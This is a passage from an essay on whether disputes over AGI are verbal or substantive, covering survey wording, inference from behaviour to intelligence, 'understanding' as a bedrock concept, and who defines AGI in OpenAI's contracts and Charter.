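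Wording can also distort what a survey reports. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked what percentage of its panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. The institute then reported the answers as the chances of each scenario, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that most of the panel will.

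The two terms of the formula also don't correspond exactly to verbal and substantive disagreement. If either question produced an earlier date, it should have been the one about occupations, so the gap between tasks and occupations can't be an ordinary difference in meaning. Respondents seem to have pictured something different when they read "occupation", or to have thought less carefully about one of the questions. The spread within a definition can also hide verbal differences, since one person may take "every task" to include folding laundry while another thinks only of office work.

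Part of the spread comes from individual forecasters' own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its panel, attributes about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to uncertainty within each expert and about half to disagreement between experts. If an expert whose median date is 2050 thinks 2035 quite possible, she disagrees less with someone who says 2035 than their two dates suggest.

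## What remains when the facts are agreed

Suppose everyone in the dispute agreed on Astra's test results, how often it fails, how much help it needs and what it has done for the companies that use it. Some would still ask whether it is really intelligent or only produces what an intelligent being would produce. Others would think that nothing more about Astra was in doubt, but would still argue over whether people ought to call it AGI.

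### From behaviour to intelligence

Chen and colleagues base their claim in *Nature* on how people judge one another. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they observe that nobody peers inside other people's heads to check for understanding. We infer it from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, and the evidence accumulates although no single test is decisive. They would apply the same standard to machines. When critics answer each success by predicting a failure slightly further on, Chen and colleagues call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

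Maudlin, who raised the look-up table against them, calls this an inference to the best explanation, which means believing whatever would best explain what we observe. He accepts this kind of reasoning but thinks it has to use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that fruit grew on a plant. If she knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Engineers built language models to produce text like ours, so Maudlin sees no bias in requiring more evidence for a model than for a person.

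We can put his point in terms of probability. Let B be the behaviour we observe. Then:

odds of intelligence after seeing B = odds before × P(B if intelligent) / P(B if not intelligent).

A good conversation is very strong evidence that a human stranger is intelligent, because an unintelligent person would almost never hold one. It may be much weaker evidence when the speaker is a machine trained on billions of human sentences. Suppose an intelligent speaker has a 99% chance of holding a good conversation. If an unintelligent speaker has a 0.1% chance, the conversation should move an observer from even odds to 990 to 1 in favor of intelligence. If an unintelligent speaker has a 50% chance, the same conversation should move her only to about 2 to 1.

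Chen and colleagues have a good answer to one version of this doubt. As Johnson explains, critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" think the models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. But models have now solved open problems in mathematics. That success would be unlikely if the critics' hypothesis were true, so it counts heavily against it.

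Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, has a more radical objection: tests cannot tell intelligence from a simulation of it. If a simulation is good enough, B is equally likely either way, so the fraction is 1 and no test changes the odds. Chen's complaint about retreating critics doesn't apply to Feser, who doesn't need to predict that the machine will fail at anything. But no test result could support him either, so he needs a separate argument that machines cannot think. He believes that thought involves grasping abstract concepts, which no purely physical process could do. His objection gives people a reason to dismiss Astra's scores only if they accept that argument.

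Maudlin's doubt differs from Feser's because it concerns a fact about the machine. Another commenter asked him whether any performance, however good, would persuade him that a system unlike us was intelligent. He said no, because the look-up table shows that output alone is never enough. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. But the look-up table does show that two systems can give the same answers in very different ways, and that we might reasonably care which way a system uses.

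Even if everyone agreed on every test result, that question would remain open. Maudlin admits that nobody understands how people produce intelligent behaviour, and Bergen, one of the four, says of the models that "we do not understand why we were successful". But researchers can investigate, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out at Daily Nous that they already intervene on models' internal activity to work out what kind of processing produces an answer.

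The two sides also use "world model" differently. Critics say that language models lack a world model, meaning an internal representation of their surroundings. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. By that definition, a system that answers enough "what if" questions has a world model, however it works internally. The two sides may therefore agree about every answer the system gives and every part of its workings, and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

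### Whether there is one thing to infer

Magnus doubts that human-level intelligence, which he calls a "complicated grab bag of abilities", is definite enough for us to infer that a machine has it. He thinks the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one sort of thing. On his view, the answer to the title question of the *Nature* comment is yes in one sense and no in another, and more evidence about the machines won't change that.

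Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting at Daily Nous, traces part of the confusion to Turing. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation any other Turing machine can, given a description of that machine. Easwaran suspects that people have mixed this precise idea with whatever sort of intelligence humans have, and so come to believe in a "general" intelligence that has no limits. He accepts that people are more general than thermostats, but he thinks some animals, corporations and AI systems differ from us so much that neither side is "more general" than the other.

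Two people could accept the same success rates for two systems and still disagree over which is more generally intelligent, because they weight the problems differently. Suppose system A solves 90% of mathematical problems and 20% of practical ones, and system B solves 40% and 80%. If half of all problems are mathematical, A averages 55% and B 60%. If 70% are mathematical, A averages 69% and B 52%. The order changes when mathematics makes up about 55% of the problems. Easwaran notes that the best-known formal definition of universal intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, also depends on a particular probability distribution over problems. Some philosophers believe that one distribution is objectively correct. Easwaran finds it implausible that anything could be universally intelligent if no distribution is objectively correct.

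Chen and colleagues call the view that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in humans, coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. That is reasonable for a short article, though it means they conclude only that if people have general intelligence, the models do too. Magnus could accept this and still think the claim that people have general intelligence is too vague to be worth asserting. But a vague concept can be useful. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argued that the success of research on human intelligence is a good reason to take the concept seriously, whether or not anyone can define it. However, that research is about people, whose abilities tend to rise and fall together, and the models' abilities don't.

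### Is "understanding" a bedrock concept?

Feser and Chen might agree about performance, mechanism and how to weight problems, and still disagree about whether a machine understands anything. Under the method of elimination, a disagreement is usually verbal if nobody can state it in other words, unless it is about a bedrock concept, which is too basic to restate.

In Chalmers's example, two people agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, but still disagree over whether it is conscious. Saying that the mouse has experiences, or that there is something it is like to be a mouse, only repeats the original claim. Chalmers thinks their disagreement is real, but Daniel Dennett thought that once we have settled what a creature can detect, report and do, any further question about its consciousness is empty. So philosophers also disagree about which concepts are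 bedrock, a question Chalmers considers as hard as any in philosophy.

He has no foolproof way to recognise a bedrock concept, but he mentions some signs. Such a concept resists analysis yet keeps appearing in analyses of other concepts, and nobody can find a more basic dispute that explains disputes about it. His own candidates include consciousness, some uses of "ought", and perhaps explanation, but not intelligence or understanding. He expects other philosophers to add intentional states, which are states that are about something, such as a belief about Paris. Understanding would presumably be one of these.

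The case for treating "understanding" as bedrock rests on examples such as John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for matching Chinese symbols, and his answers persuade people outside that somebody in the room understands Chinese. Many people feel sure that nobody does, even when they seem to know every fact about how the man performs and why his method works, and they think this is a claim that could be true or false. If it is, Feser and Chen may use "understand" in the same sense, and one of them is wrong. Interpreting them charitably, as Hirsch recommends, would then lead us to conclude too quickly that they mean different things.

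The case against begins with what people say when asked what the machine lacks. In Chalmers's example, two people who disagree about whether an animal can see may disagree about whether its eyes work, or they may agree about the eyes and disagree about whether it has visual experiences. "Understanding" seems to have several senses too. Someone who denies that Astra understands a bread recipe may expect it to fail when asked what happens with twice the yeast. She may think it has merely stored similar recipes, which is a claim about mechanism, or she may mean that it has no experience of bread. If she and her opponent agreed on all three points, it is hard to say what else they would be arguing about.

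Someone who thinks "understanding" is a bedrock concept, too basic to explain in other terms, would insist that the two sides still disagree about whether the machine's words are about bread. Cohnitz's warning that philosophers can always claim to have reached bedrock applies here. "Intelligence" is a much weaker candidate for bedrock than "understanding". People apply it by degrees to children, dogs and chess programs, and Chen and colleagues, Chollet and Hendrycks have all explained what they mean by it in other terms.

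Some of the remaining disagreement is about consciousness. The commenters on Leiter Reports who contrast the models with people often mention embodiment and lived experience, which tests of ability don't measure. One commenter noted that developers train the models to say that they are not conscious, so their denials are not evidence either way. But consciousness may not be necessary for intelligence. Another commenter proposed that intelligent action is the exercise of a skill, which requires a system to represent itself as doing one thing in order to achieve another. He thought that an AI agent might well meet this condition, and that we could find out without deciding whether it is conscious.

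Some people want to know how to treat the machine. The commenter who described the models' training said that one of the most important reasons to care about "human intelligence" is that we need to decide whether AI systems are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. He predicted that society would say no, because saying yes would be inconvenient and the models will not make trouble on their own behalf, and he concluded that the models are not humanly intelligent. The prediction may be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since people can deny moral standing to beings that have it. Intelligence also seems the wrong test. A newborn baby has moral status though it can solve no problems, and nobody thinks a chess program gains moral status by winning.

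The moral question is serious and isn't verbal, since by Chalmers's account it involves the bedrock "ought". But few of the people who argued over Astra in September were asking it. LeCun, Marcus and Walsh denied that machines had reached human level because of things the machines could not do. If they learned that the machines could do those things, they would have to say whether they also cared about understanding and consciousness.

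### Arguing about how to use the word

Metalinguistic negotiation, the attempt to get others to adopt one's own usage, takes its name from a 2013 article by the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell. One of their examples is an argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both parties may know everything about the horse's races and understand what the other means. They disagree about whether the word "athlete" should cover animals, which matters because people admire and honour athletes.

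Chen and colleagues want people to call current models AGI, and say that doing so is "a wake-up call". Todd wants people to avoid the name so that they don't relax. Both want the public to take AI more seriously, but they disagree about which usage would do that. Researchers could test this by giving two randomly assigned groups the same description of what current systems can do, telling one that AGI has arrived and the other that it hasn't but may soon, and asking both how worried they are and what they would want governments to do. The results might change Todd's mind about the word without changing any of his beliefs about the machines.

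Chalmers takes such questions seriously. He borrows the phrase "the ethics of terminology" from Charles Sanders Peirce and interprets astronomers' argument about Pluto as a debate over what "planet" ought to include. The words we choose affect which questions people raise and which inferences they draw. Using "AGI" for a narrow or a demanding concept would not change what ideal reasoners believed about Astra, but it does make a difference to newspaper readers. Magnus notes that "AGI" is often a synonym for superintelligence and brings to mind film robots such as C-3PO. Someone who uses the word in a modest sense may therefore suggest far more than she means.

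In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the name "essentially contested" to certain concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, that people seem to argue over without end. Such a concept expresses approval of something complex, whose parts different people rank differently. The rivals appeal to a shared exemplar, and each claims to follow it best and defends their own use of the concept, knowing that others dispute it. Gallie did not think the rivals were confused, and he thought their competition could improve everyone's understanding of the thing they admired.

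Aguilera Briones thinks that "general intelligence" has several of these features but leaves open whether the parties share an exemplar. The obvious candidate is the human being. Chen and colleagues call humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence", LeCun appeals to the teenage driver, and Walsh to the eight-year-old. Each emphasizes a different human achievement. If the concept is contested in Gallie's sense, we should expect new results to shift the argument without ending it. Belkin's remark in Johnson's article that the topic challenges "human exceptionalism" suggests why some people might keep denying that AGI has arrived even if a machine matched every human ability. But the comparison with democracy is limited, because AGI(profile) comes with a score and nobody has proposed to settle what democracy is by running a benchmark.

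Carnap's explication, the deliberate revision of meaning that Vermeulen recommends, is another way to deal with a disputed word. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described how zoologists replaced the ordinary concept of a fish, which had included whales, with a more exact one that excluded them. Zoologists could state more general laws with the new concept, which made it better for zoology but no truer than Ishmael's. Carnap required a new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, with simplicity the least important.

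Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI is similar to the ordinary idea because it compares machines with an educated adult, and more exact because it fixes ten abilities and their weights. It is less clear that the definition is fruitful, because nobody has yet shown that the total score predicts anything else we care about, such as how many jobs a system could do. Researchers could test this by comparing systems' scores with their later performance at work. Chen and colleagues declined to stipulate a definition and instead refined the concept by considering cases, from Einstein to aliens and oracles. That keeps their concept close to ordinary usage but makes it less exact.

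### Where the word has had consequences

A verbal question can matter a great deal when an agreement depends on the word. Chalmers's example is a Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether contradiction counts as argument is a question about a word, but the answer determines whether he got what he paid for. Verbal questions can also matter when a word has strong associations. If a community decides that an act counts as "torture", its attitude to the act may change greatly, even if everyone already knew exactly what happened.

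The licence that Microsoft received from 2019 under its partnership with OpenAI excluded AGI, so the companies needed some way to decide when OpenAI had built it. According to Aguilera Briones, public reporting and later disclosures indicate that OpenAI would make the initial determination. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. As an explication, this definition is very exact but hardly similar to the ordinary idea of AGI, because a company could reach that figure with a clever advertising system, and a machine with every human ability might never make a profit.

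In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and programming interface would last until AGI. OpenAI would still declare its arrival, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Unless the contract specified a definition of AGI, the panel would have had to choose one, the same problem that arises in this dispute. Studying usage could settle who wins the prize in Chalmers's squirrel example, but a panel that studied how people use "AGI" would have found at least five different uses.

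The companies changed the terms again in April 2026, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and no longer tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents don't explain why, or show whether the panel still has any function. By September, when Brockman said that we are in the "AGI era", the clause had lost most of its power to affect OpenAI's largest partnership. His remark to journalists would not have been a formal declaration under the earlier terms, but it would have been far more delicate.

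In February 2024 Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, sued it in California and asked the court to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. He claimed that it was, that Microsoft's licence therefore didn't cover it, and that OpenAI had broken its founding promise to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. His lawyers cited a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4, though the researchers had never declared that AGI had arrived. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed about what that early version did but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence.

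Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, shortly before a hearing, so the court never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. That August he sued again, this time in federal court, focusing on his allegation that OpenAI's leaders had misled him about remaining a non-profit. If the first case had gone ahead, further tests of GPT-4 would have been of little use until the judge had worked out what the parties meant by "AGI" in whatever agreement they made. They had probably not settled on a definition exact enough to classify GPT-4.

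OpenAI has also made a promise that depends on what counts as AGI. Its 2018 Charter says that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. The promise could matter a great deal, since it would require OpenAI to give up a race it might be about to lose. But the Charter doesn't specify who judges how close a rival is. Read literally, a declaration that OpenAI has already built AGI would also end the promise, because nobody else could then get there first. OpenAI's leaders have not drawn that conclusion in public, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask which sense of "AGI" an arrival claim uses.

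### Who writes the definition and who applies it

These cases led Aguilera Briones to add a governance audit to the ratings in DAF-AGI, which assess how well a definition works as a public test. The audit covers who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may change the definition. The audit has no score because Aguilera Briones thinks a mark such as "partly independent" would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The table summarises the findings for four definitions and one contract.

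| Definition | Who wrote it | Who decides that a system meets it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI, which has interests in both an early and a late arrival | Nobody specified | OpenAI, with no published procedure |
| DeepMind's levels | Researchers at Google DeepMind and co-authors | Only the researchers, in their own assessments | The researchers, with no published procedure |
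| Ten cognitive abilities | A large group from many institutions | The group, using its own tests | The group can change the tests, but not the psychological theory behind them |
| ARC-AGI | Chollet and a non-profit foundation | Open competition with fixed scoring rules | The designers, in public, numbered versions |
| OpenAI–Microsoft terms of October 2025 | The two companies | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | The two companies, in private |

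An early arrival of AGI helps OpenAI raise money, while a late one can spare it regulation and contractual trouble. Aguilera Briones seems right to add that such a benefit proves neither that a definition is wrong nor that somebody chose it dishonestly. The audit would not have established whether GPT-4 was AGI in 2024, but it would have shown that one of the companies with a stake in the question had the power to answer it.

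Aguilera Briones also worries about governments that import definitions. Mitchell warned in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (*Science*, 2024) that technology companies and whole governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would entail, while researchers still disagreed about whether the term was coherent. A government that writes a company's definition into its rules gives that company some influence over when the rules apply. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their clause when it no longer suited them, but a country that had adopted the same threshold would have had no part in the renegotiation. In Aguilera Briones's view, a small country can adopt a shared standard instead of writing its own definition, provided it has people who can examine the standard, dispute it and refuse later changes.

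The audit has the same weakness as the ratings, because one person designed and applied it. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that its conclusions fit a wider research programme on national control of algorithms, and that its author would benefit professionally if governments took it up. Independence doesn't guarantee quality either. A neutral committee could write a definition that nobody can test, and ARC Prize's careful procedure for revising its benchmark has made scores from different versions hard to compare. But the audit's questions are easy to ask, and a reader could have applied them to Huang's post in September without any technical knowledge.

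### Dropping the word or keeping it

The case for dropping "AGI" is that people can ask everything they want to know without it. A company can ask whether an agent will do its accounts reliably, and a government can ask whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid. The safety frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic already use thresholds for particular capabilities, and Aguilera Briones points out that most research on controlling AI systems continues without anyone deciding whether a system is AGI. OpenAI's chief executive has questioned how useful the term is, though the company still raises money on the promise of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft, the two companies with the most at stake in the term, have reduced its role in their contract.

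A commenter on Leiter Reports compared the situation to a visit from aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. People would argue over whether rock-staring is a game, since it is a form of play but involves no choices. "Game" was always a loose category, but that caused no trouble until something so unfamiliar turned up. He thought we should invent new categories for AI instead of fitting it into the old ones.

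Those who would keep the word can reply that new categories don't replace old words. "AGI" is in the Charter, in forecasting questions and in government strategies, and critics who stop using it will leave others to decide what it means. Marcus made roughly this complaint in his reply to Huang. The word also covers a possibility that a list of separate capabilities leaves out, that they might all come together in one system. A single machine that can do accounts, learn a new trade in a week and run a laboratory could change how many people any employer needs. We need some term for that possibility, even if we disagree about exactly where it begins.

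The case for dropping the word "AGI" seems much stronger when money, law or a promise depends on whether a system qualifies than it does in conversation. People who use the word loosely in conversation can explain themselves when somebody objects, but the parties to a contract may not get the chance until they are in court, when each will have a reason to prefer a different definition. They would do better to list the tasks a system must perform, the success rate it must reach and the amount of human help it may have, and to name somebody outside both companies who will judge the result.
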